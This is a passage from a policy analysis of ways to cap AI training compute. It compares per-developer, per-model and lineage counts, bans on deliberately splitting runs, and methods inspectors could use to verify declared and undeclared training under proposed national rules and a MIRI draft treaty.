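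ChinaTalk uses the same reasoning to argue that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. If American companies kept new models private for another six months, Chinese laboratories would go roughly six months without new models to distill, and the gap might change little. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, or a little over three months for each doubling, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

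The conclusion does not hold for a cap of 10^24. Lowering the largest run from 10^26 to 10^24 is a hundredfold cut, or between six and seven doublings. By the same rule of thumb, that equals about 22 months, more than the estimated lead. This extrapolation is crude because IFP compares laboratories' total compute, not single runs. Chinese developers would also lose their best teacher models and might take much longer than 22 months to pass the old American models. But developers in a country that adopted such a low cap alone would probably end up distilling models trained elsewhere.

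American developers already build on foreign models. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69 percent of new open-model fine-tunes and adaptations by February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. A national cap could apply the 10^23 allowance to foreign models above the limit, whether the developer used their parameters or their outputs. This would block large new student models trained on the outputs of those foreign models but still permit ordinary fine-tuning. The MIRI draft starts from an agreement between the United States and China, which would close the largest market for teacher models above the cap, though a company in a third country could still sell model outputs to developers in both countries.

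## Per-developer counting

Under per-developer counting, a regulator adds up the computation that one organisation uses in a set period and compares the total with a cap. The evidence is a record of chips and hours, which companies keep anyway. The regulator does not need to know which teacher models a company used or trace them through resellers. A cap of 10^24 FLOP a year is about the output of 64 H100 chips running all year at half their top speed.

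The closest published design comes from felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay that proposes three limits for each company:

- a yearly cap on all the computation it uses for research and development
- a tax on research computation below the cap, which rises with use and spares small companies
- a cap on any single training run, so that it can't put its whole allowance into one model

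A company would get a higher yearly cap if it had an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. The essay gives no figures for these limits.

A cap on each run lets a laboratory carry out thousands of small experiments and use what it learns to make the next permitted run more capable. Limiting these experiments slows progress in training methods, though only in the medium to long term. Companies also learn from published work and from one another, so felipecalerof concedes that a cap on the whole field might be necessary as well.

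### What a count of final runs leaves out

The final training run of a released model takes up a small part of a laboratory's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took the Chinese companies' spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs.

| Company | Period | Spending on research computation | Share spent on final runs |
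|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A regulator who added up only final training runs would miss the 77 to 90 percent of spending that went on experiments, synthetic data, tests of ideas and models that the companies never released. These estimates are rough. The share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo video models are excluded, and the cost of one of those models could be from $5 million to $51 million.

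These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Failed jobs and waiting leave chips idle more often during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If experiments used the chips half as efficiently as final runs did, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5 percent of its research FLOP.

A cap on all research is therefore much stricter than a cap of the same size on each run. If a company with 10^24 FLOP a year split its compute in OpenAI's proportions, it would have between 10^23 and 1.75×10^23 for final runs. To allow one final run of 10^24, the drafters would have to set the yearly cap at roughly 6×10^24 to 10^25. But a company that copied known methods could skip most experiments and put the whole 10^25 into one model, so the design also needs a separate cap on single runs.

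### Choosing the period and the computation

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per calendar year, a developer could use the full amount in December and again in January. A rolling count prevents this because the regulator always totals the previous 12 months. A shorter period would spread use more evenly but would hinder ordinary training. Under a quarterly cap of 2.5×10^23 FLOP, for instance, a developer would have to stretch a run of 9×10^23 FLOP over four quarters.

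If compute is counted by calendar year, the developer in Case A could finish its four stages of 9×10^23 in about 25 months. It would train one stage in December and one in each of the next three Januaries. With a rolling count, it would need about three years.

Either way, the per-developer cap allows a model with 3.6×10^24 FLOP behind it, but spreading the training over several years may not gain the developer much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If that continues, one FLOP after three years would achieve as much as 27 in the first year. Even if every stage used the newest methods available at the time, the first three together would add less than half of what the last achieved alone, so training a new model from scratch in the last year would get most of the benefit. The loophole is therefore small, though it would grow if a cap on research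 slowed the improvement in methods.

felipecalerof proposes counting computation as research if the company either controls it or pays for it through another company's service, and the outputs benefit its research in some way. The total would be in FLOP and include failed runs, so the company couldn't lower it by leaving out an abandoned branch.

A broad per-developer count also avoids some harder questions about which compute to attribute to which model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a developer that uses a powerful model to discover a better design and then trains a new model on that design with less compute. Under a per-model rule, someone must decide whether any of the earlier compute counts toward the new model. Under a per-developer count, the search and the new training both go into the company's total for the year, so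 no one has to make that decision.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let developers exclude from the count any work that only reduces risks to society, if they justify each exemption in a report that others can audit. An auditor would still have to separate safety work from work that improves the model, as under a lineage count.

### Rules that already look at the company

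Some state laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would fall below the threshold.

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose dropping the model test in most cases. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. They offer it as an illustration and say lawmakers could change the amount or count only spending on computation.

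Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument concerns models like o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations above which SB 1047 would have covered a model, yet it outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming. Dozens of such models working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model. Other risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any model, such as failing to protect a valuable training method from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as whole firms because a change in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

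The comparison supports supervising companies more than it supports capping them. At about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $1 billion would buy 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the seven cases. The trigger would also leave out MiniMax and Z.ai, unless each spent close to $800 million or more on salaries and other research costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare smaller companies, which is sensible for reporting duties, but a cap that exempted companies of that size would let them train far above 10^24 FLOP.

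### Proposals to limit a laboratory's total

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP. IFP uses "pacing" to mean moving computation from risky AI research to inference and applications once development passes some threshold.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives tentative figures. Each leading company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computation to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent while regulators worked out the details. As a stopgap, the government could set the customer minimum at 100 percent, which would amount to a pause.

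Publication makes the safety minimum easier to enforce. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was safety research, because a company that used the computation to improve its models would be sharing the results with its competitors. Some projects would still help the company, and the AI Futures Project assumes that these gains are worth another 5 percent of the company's computation.

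A cap set as a share of a company's computation, unlike a fixed number of FLOP, rises with the company's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025. Five percent of those chips, running at half speed, would perform about 1.4×10^27 FLOP a year, or 1,400 times a cap of 10^24.

A limit set as a percentage of a company's computing power also rises as the company grows. OpenAI divided its 2025 computation about equally between research and customers, so a 5 percent limit would cut its research computation roughly tenfold. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, 5 percent of the total would equal the original research computation after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project proposes that regulators measure the models' abilities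 and adjust the percentages, which could correct for this if they acted quickly.

The AI Futures Project also considers a rule that would let companies use models for AI research only if those models finished training at least nine months earlier. This would restrict how a company uses computation but not how much it uses.

The number of people working on such limits has grown quickly. ChinaTalk lists Anton Leicht of Carnegie and Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, among those who have set out how the US might pace development. Supporting pacing does not mean supporting a halt. Leicht, for example, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in March 2026.

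### A yearly cap applied to Cases A to G

The table applies a cap of 10^24 FLOP per developer in any 12-month period. It leaves out experiments, and counting them would use up the allowance sooner.

| Case | Computation by one developer | All within a year | Spread over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: four stages | 3.6×10^24 | Forbidden from the second stage | Allowed, one stage a year |
| B: four merged branches | 2.1×10^24 | Forbidden from the second branch | Allowed over three years |
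| C: student of an older teacher | 5.1×10^23 | Allowed | Allowed |
| D: ten models in a chain | 3×10^24, or 3.9×10^24 with data writing | Forbidden from the fourth model, or the third with data writing | Allowed over four years, or five with data writing |
| E: two affiliated firms | 6×10^23 each | Allowed unless the rule joins the firms | Allowed |
| F: five unrelated models | 1.5×10^24 | Forbidden from the fourth model | Allowed over two years |
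| G: hospital fine-tuning | 10^20 | Allowed | Allowed |

Per-developer counting allows the hospital in Case G, which strict per-model and lineage counts forbid. The hospital uses a ten-thousandth of the yearly allowance and doesn't need to know how its model was made.

Per-developer counting also makes Case B easier to police than lineage counting does, because the developer exceeds the cap while training the second branch, which takes many chip-hours, rather than at the merge.

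The count misses Case C because the teacher's training isn't part of the 12-month total for the student model's developer. If one company trained both within 12 months, the two runs would count together. In Case F, the laboratory has to cancel or postpone two harmless models, though five independent laboratories could each train one without exceeding the cap. Because the outcome depends on who owns the laboratories and not on the models, the definition of a developer matters more here than in any other count.

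### Who counts as one developer

A developer can evade a per-developer cap by setting up another company. The usual remedy is a test of common control, like California's definition of an affiliate. If the two firms in Case E have the same parent, the regulator adds their compute totals, gets 1.2×10^24 and forbids the second half of the training.

A control test doesn't cover independent firms that work together. Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership. Read strictly, that definition would combine all of the partners' work, so two large laboratories that shared one small project would have a single allowance. A narrower rule could count the whole joint project toward each partner's total and count their other work separately. Each firm in Case E would then be responsible for 1.2×10^24, even without a common owner.

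If the second firm buys the checkpoint, there may be no partnership. Casper and colleagues would count the computation behind the purchase, estimating it from market prices if the seller doesn't disclose it. They would exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, because the history of open models is often impossible to reconstruct. A firm could therefore publish its checkpoint and let another continue the training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their definition prevents this only if the two firms have a contract.

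Companies can also merge or split during the year. If a firm that has used 7×10^23 buys one that has used 6×10^23, their joint total exceeds the 10^24 cap although neither firm broke it. The rule could allow the purchase but forbid new training until the rolling total falls below the cap. A company that has exhausted its allowance could also move its staff and checkpoints into a spin-off with a total of zero, so the drafters would have to make the new company inherit the old total.

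Under felipecalerof's principle, the compute a contractor uses to generate data for a laboratory counts toward the laboratory's total. It should not also count toward the contractor's, because a data company that did 3×10^23 FLOP of work for each of four laboratories would then exceed the cap without training a model. If the contractor keeps the data and sells it again, the full amount of compute should count toward each buyer's total. Otherwise, the buyers could divide it among themselves.

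Computation on rented chips has to count toward the total of the developer that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computation a laboratory uses from what it owns, because some laboratories mainly rent from cloud companies. A rule based on ownership would count all the customers' computation toward the cloud company's total, and almost none of these laboratories' computation toward their own.

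Cloud bills are an easy first check on a developer's compute use. An H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic needs about 281,000 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. At $1.50 an hour, the low end of Denain and Wu's price range, that costs about $420,000, so a customer who spends well below that is very unlikely to be over the cap. With 8-bit arithmetic, that cost falls by about half. But a developer could spend $100,000 with each of ten providers, and none of them would see the total. The check works only if providers verify who their customers are and report the hours to one regulator.

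### Large firms with many products

A per-developer cap gives a company with thirty product teams the same allowance as a company with one. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP a year and each of the thirty teams trains a model with 5×10^22 FLOP, the company's total is 1.5×10^24 FLOP and ten teams have to stop, although each model uses only a twentieth of the cap. Thirty separate start-ups could use 3×10^25 FLOP in total, because each would have its own cap. A university with fifty research groups would have the same problem as the company.

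The drafters could count only the training of general-purpose AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition does. That would exempt weather forecasting, speech recognition and protein models, but it would not help a company whose thirty teams all build products by adapting language models, as is now common.

Companies could also trade unused allowances, as they do with carbon permits. felipecalerof rejects this because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while a FLOP at a leading laboratory is riskier than one at a start-up. A tax would have some of the same advantages as trading, since a company would keep its most valuable research and drop the rest.

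The lower the cap, the more companies a regulator has to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier regulation to concern five to ten American firms. A cap of 10^24 FLOP a year could affect any organisation with more than about 64 H100s in constant use. A much higher cap would bind only the leaders and let their followers catch up, as felipecalerof points out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a cap aimed only at them would probably leave most of it uncapped.

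### When spending moves from training to inference

A developer who reaches a limit on training compute can use more compute to run the finished model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured this tradeoff on GPQA science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. By the usual sizing rule, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters and uses a third as much computation per token, so it would need only four or five times as many FLOP for inference.

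Extra inference can make up for less training only up to a point. Scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, one of OpenAI's open-weight models gained about five times as much from each extra token as a smaller one trained with a ninth of the computation.

A per-developer count can include inference, but including all of it would limit how much the company could serve its customers. Suppose a company with a billion customers serves a model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-R1 has. A cap of 10^24 operations a year would allow about 37 tokens per customer per day, roughly two sentences. The drafters would have to set a much higher total or count only inference used for research.

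Counting research inference closes a gap in per-run and per-model rules. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, then uses 5×10^24 FLOP running it to write and select training data for a successor. A per-run cap does not count the compute used to write the data, and the European per-model rules exempt that compute if the laboratory publishes the data. A per-developer count includes it either way.

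Per-developer counting is weakest at separating research from customer service. felipecalerof suggests checking a company's reported research by subtracting its inference from the total computation it owns, but a dishonest company could label research as inference. At OpenAI's size in December 2025, mislabelling 1 percent of its customer computation for three days would hide more than 10^24 FLOP. Audits of ordinary records are unlikely to be that accurate, so a 10^24 FLOP cap on research would be almost impossible to verify at a company of that size that also serves the public. It would be easier to verify at a firm with a few hundred chips and no customers.

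A laboratory could also use customer requests for research, either by training on the conversations or by paying an outside company to use its model and send back the best answers. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the inference was really for customers. This agreement would be harder to evade than a rule that tried to count the useful part of each conversation, but it would also stop a company from learning from its customers' complaints.

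Under a fixed yearly compute cap, even an honest company would be able to generate more synthetic data every year. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of standard tests, fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year for a given score. Cheaper chips explain some of that, but smaller models and better methods also reduce the FLOP needed for each answer. A regulator who wanted to hold the amount of synthetic data steady would have to keep lowering the cap.

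## Bans on deliberate splitting, and how a breach would be found

Every way of counting computation draws a boundary around a run, a model, a family of models or a company, and a developer can plan its training to stay just inside that boundary. Lawmakers who can't foresee every such plan can ban otherwise lawful acts when they are done to avoid a limit. Under such a ban, a company could train its model further because customers wanted a better one, but it would break the law if it did the same computation in the same order because it had divided one large run to get under the cap.

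### Splitting cash deposits

The best-known ban on deliberate splitting concerns cash. American banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to "structure" transactions to evade that report. Under the Treasury's regulations, structuring can involve any amounts, at one bank or several, on one day or many, and no single deposit has to exceed $10,000.

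The regulations also require a bank to add up cash deposits made on one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. If a shopkeeper deposits $9,000 in the morning and $4,000 in the afternoon, the bank must report $13,000, whatever her reasons. If she deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, neither deposit triggers a report, and she has committed a crime only if she split the money to avoid the report. She might have split it for another reason, such as insurance that covers no more than $10,000 of cash in the shop.

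Enforcement has been hard on honest people. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to show only that the defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS had enforced the ban mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. In 2019 Congress limited IRS seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that its owner had split to hide another crime.

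### Group explosions

Arms control offers a precedent for a rule against splitting that applies regardless of purpose. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped US and Soviet underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons. It left out explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so either country could have described a weapon test as engineering work. A 1976 treaty applied the same limit to peaceful explosions.

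Engineers sometimes wanted to set off several charges almost at once, which could have concealed an oversized blast. The 1976 treaty therefore defines a group explosion as two or more blasts, each no more than five seconds after the one before, at points that can be connected by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. A group's total yield may not exceed 150 kilotons unless the other country can identify each blast and determine its yield, and it may never exceed 1,500 kilotons.

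If the Soviet Union had set off three 60-kiloton charges two seconds apart, and the Americans had no way to measure each one, it would have broken the treaty whatever its reasons. A rule that doesn't depend on motive suits governments that distrust each other, since neither can demand the other's internal papers.

The five-second interval would not work for AI training, because the second stage of a training run builds on everything the first stage achieved, even a year later, whereas two explosions an hour apart don't add up to a bigger bomb. A rule for training has to group runs by what passes between them, such as parameters. The treaty's condition about measurement is easier to adapt. A regulator could add together the compute of a developer's runs unless the developer shows that nothing passed from one to another.

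### The clause missing from the MIRI draft

Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft has no clause against splitting training, but Article V bans splitting up groups of chips. Governments must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and they may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". The same sentence also bans doing so to take a set of chips outside the definition of a registered cluster, with no mention of evasion. Read broadly, this could cover someone who owns 20 H100s and sells six they no longer need.

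*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lacks a clause on splitting training. The gap matters more there than in Scher and colleagues' version, which requires inspectors to approve each run in writing. Under the book's draft, a government that declares a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may treat 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. A busy agency could therefore let a whole series of stages through without deciding on any of them.

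A matching clause could forbid anyone to divide training among runs, models or organisations in order to produce a model that Article IV would prohibit if it came from a single run. Under Article II of the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is already presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that aim. To help enforce the new clause, negotiators could similarly presume an intent to evade whenever one run continues from the parameters of another, and let the developer show otherwise.

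### Certainty and reach

The main advantage of a purpose test is that it covers methods nobody has thought of yet. New York's abandoned distillation clause described one technique and did not cover close variations on it. A ban on deliberate splitting would cover those variations, and any later substitute for merging or distillation, without an amendment.

A ban on deliberate splitting burdens developers who can't tell in advance whether they are complying. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^23 FLOP, sells it for a year and then adds another 9×10^23 because a competitor has overtaken it. An early email from its chief engineer reads, "We can always train it further next year." A prosecutor could call that a plan to split the run, and the company could reply that it was ordinary foresight. A second company with identical training logs and no such email would be safe. A careful company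 might avoid the second stage, or stop putting its training plans in writing.

A developer's purpose also doesn't matter if the aim is to keep dangerous models from existing, because the model is equally capable whatever the developer intended. Scher and colleagues similarly note that the international protocol on blinding laser weapons bans weapons specifically designed to blind people, which doesn't stop someone from accidentally making a weapon that blinds. They want their own agreement to prevent accidents too.

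Someone also has to judge why a developer split a run. Within one country, a court can order a company to hand over its documents. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides, only by consensus, whether a country has committed a violation. Its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself.

A ban on deliberate splitting therefore works best as a backstop, as it does for cash transactions. The main rule would add up linked runs automatically, and the ban would cover cases that rule failed to anticipate. Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty. Under Article VIII of the draft, a division of the agency would answer researchers' questions about whether their work is restricted, and developers could ask it the same about a planned series of models.

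### Evidence of a plan

Training code can reveal a developer's intentions. Developers usually reduce the step size during a run to near zero by the end, often along a curve shaped like half a cosine wave. If the developer in Case A had set this schedule for the full 3.6×10^24 FLOP and stopped after a quarter of it, the step size would still be about 85 percent of its peak. An inspector reading the code would see that the developer had planned a longer run. The developer might still have stopped for an innocent reason, such as running out of money.

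Employees are the other main source of evidence. Article X of the MIRI draft protects anyone who reports evasion of verification or false declarations, and it covers contractors, suppliers and family members as well as staff. Confidentiality agreements can't be used against them, and other countries must offer them asylum. These protections matter more under a purpose test than under a simple count, because a chip log can't record why someone stopped a run.

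### Estimating the size of a declared run

For any count, an inspector first has to know how much computation each declared run used. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues work out the estimate from parameters and tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It has 405 billion parameters, and their figure implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

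A more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, about 6 percent more. The difference comes partly from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation per token when texts are long, and the simple formula ignores this. The error is small because only about 5 percent of Llama's training used very long texts. It would be larger for a model trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, which developers could end up doing if they train on long reasoning exercises.

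The hardware estimate starts from the chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a top speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second. Large runs typically achieve between 20 and 60 percent of top speed. Suppose an inspector knows that the chips ran for 68 days but doesn't know what share of their speed they achieved:

| Share of top speed | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.9×10^25 |
| 40 percent | 3.8×10^25 |
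| 60 percent | 5.7×10^25 |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, so the inspector needs records of the speed actually achieved.

Even when developers supply reasonable data, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates more than ten times apart as evidence of a false report. That threshold is much too loose for a cap. The developer in Case A could use 3.6 times the permitted amount and report that it had stayed within the cap, and the discrepancy would still be far less than tenfold.

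The study also suggests a third check, based on electricity use. Running at half their peak speed, H100 chips would need about 560,000 chip-hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to about 390 megawatt-hours. The power company has its own record of electricity use, whereas the developer supplies the figures for the other two checks. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own numbers can't expose a consistent fraud, and that doing so would require access to the hardware.

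Hardware records also can't easily separate two jobs that share a chip, so they don't show how much computation went into each model or into exempt work such as safety testing. A rule with many exemptions therefore depends on the parameter-based estimate, which requires developers to disclose the model's design and the size of its dataset, both of which companies guard more closely than their chip-hours.

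Unusual arithmetic can distort the count even more. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, which stores most parameters in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. They suggest that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 operations would allow a model that would normally count as nearly 4×10^25. But they derive the figure from the energy needed to run such a model, which is a poor basis for counting training operations. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting every operation in whatever format the chips use.

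### Checking where a run began

An inspector looking for staged training should start by checking the loss from the first few minutes of the run. A model with random parameters gives every token about the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A model that has already had substantial training starts much lower, typically around 2.

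A developer could submit a false log, so the MIRI draft lets the agency rerun declared work. An inspection might go like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them.
2. After training, the inspectors choose a few intervals that the developer could not have predicted, and always include the first.
3. They load the checkpoint from the start of each interval and train on the declared data.
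4. They compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

Rerunning 1 percent of a 9×10^23 FLOP training run takes 9×10^21 FLOP, or less than a week on 16 H100s. The rerun can confirm that the original run started from random parameters and used the declared data, but it would not expose undeclared distillation because it can't establish who or what wrote that data.

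A regulator could link one run to the next by registering a fingerprint of the parameter file at the start and end of every run. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and even the slightest edit to the file changes it. If the final fingerprint of one run matches the first fingerprint of another, the second run continued from the first, even if different companies carried them out, as in Case E. The absence of a match proves little, because a developer could have edited the file between runs. Inspectors would then have to compare the parameters directly, using the checkpoints that the MIRI draft lets the agency demand.

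### Runs that nobody declared

These checks help only with runs that the inspectors know about. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways of finding other runs, including identity checks on large cloud customers, a map of known clusters and reports of large chip sales.

Many of these measures suit a much higher limit than 10^24 FLOP. For example, the revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at half speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. A map of only such clusters would leave out almost every cluster capable of breaking the cap.

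Cloud records also give only an upper limit on how much training a customer did. They show how many chips it rented and for how long, but the same chips may have served users. Around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to see most of the records. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

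### The 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft supplies such an agreement and approaches undeclared runs through the chips. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered on the theory that they are too slow to do much harm. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their 16-bit speed, and achieve half of the maximum:

16 × (9.9×10^14) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second

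| Limit in the draft | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Cap on post-training | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Cap on all training | 10^24 | 2 years |

The two-year figure is reassuring, but the owner of an unregistered cluster could download an open-weight model and exceed the post-training cap in 73 days. Although that would be illegal, nobody would be monitoring the chips.

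Scher and colleagues considered a lower limit, such as eight chips, which would double all these times. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. Governments can easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The limit would also weaken if training methods kept improving. At the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a cluster would need only a third as many chips each year to produce the same model. To protect as well, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. Soon it would reach ordinary home computers, which would be wrong to monitor, according to the draft.

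### Many small clusters

A developer could still combine several unregistered clusters using low-communication training. The draft forbids this because its definition of a cluster includes any chips "networked to perform workloads together". But each owner could deny any connection to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates how well such a network would train, using a simulator based on published experiments.

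MIRI proposed a second limit on unregistered clusters, of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory (the amount in 16 H100s), because the original limit measured only speed. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so under the original limit they could hold a much larger model while staying unregistered. According to MIRI, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of training a leading-scale model in secret and means that an evader needs five times as many sites.

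The change would not have affected the run behind Covenant-72B. Its organisers expected each participant to provide at least eight B200 chips, which together are faster than 16 H100s, so the original limit would already have covered every such site.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. It argues that a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each requiring visits from technicians who might report it. Countries would also have located most existing chips when the agreement began, and inspecting one site might turn up evidence of the rest.

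The argument is persuasive for a leading-scale model, though the simulator extrapolates to sizes that nobody has tried. It is much weaker for a run just above the cap. A 10^24 run takes two years on one unregistered cluster, so eight clusters could do it in about three months, or four and a half if spreading the work wastes as much computation as Epoch AI estimates. A handful of trusted people could look after eight sites. But the model would be only slightly beyond what the cap allows, and Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin. Larger violations need more sites and are easier to find.

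The inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft are weaker than MIRI suggests when it describes the United States and China as able to inspect sites at random. The draft allows a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, only on credible information and with the consent of the whole Executive Council. Either country could therefore veto a visit to its own territory, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The version from If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority of a 15-member council. If negotiators kept the consensus rule, each government would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence services to find hidden sites in the other's territory.

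### Which records each rule needs

The rules differ a good deal in how much a developer must keep and disclose:

| Rule | Records the developer keeps | Main way to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run count | Chip logs, number of parameters and number of training tokens for each run | Compare the estimates and rerun a sample |
| Per-model count | The same for every run on the model, plus opening and closing checkpoints and logs of generated data, including discarded data | Match checkpoints from one run to the next |
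| Per-lineage count | All of the above for every ancestor, plus the source of any text that a model wrote | Compare parameters, and for text rely on purchase records and witnesses |
| Per-developer count | Hours on owned and rented chips, and a list of affiliates | Cloud bills, electricity use and chip sales |
| Ban on deliberate splitting | The records for whichever count sets the limit, plus plans, budgets and messages | Documents, interviews and whistleblowers |

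Per-developer records are the least intrusive, since an inspector can check chip-hours without seeing any code or data. Companies can also discard them soonest. With a rolling 12-month total, a company could delete them after about a year, except for any needed for an appeal or audit. Per-lineage records have to last as long as anyone might build on the model.

The parameters in one checkpoint of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Companies are more likely to object to letting outsiders see checkpoints than to the storage cost, since anyone who copied the parameters would have the product. Inspectors could reduce that risk by making their comparisons at the developer's site.

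A regulator also needs a rule for missing records, because otherwise a developer that has broken the cap would do best to delete them. The regulator could assume that the chips ran at full speed on a single model throughout the gap. For a company with 1,000 H100s, a missing month would then count as about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, well over the cap. This would give companies a strong reason to keep backups, but it would also punish a company that lost its logs in a fire, so the regulator should accept other evidence, such as electricity bills or customers' usage records.
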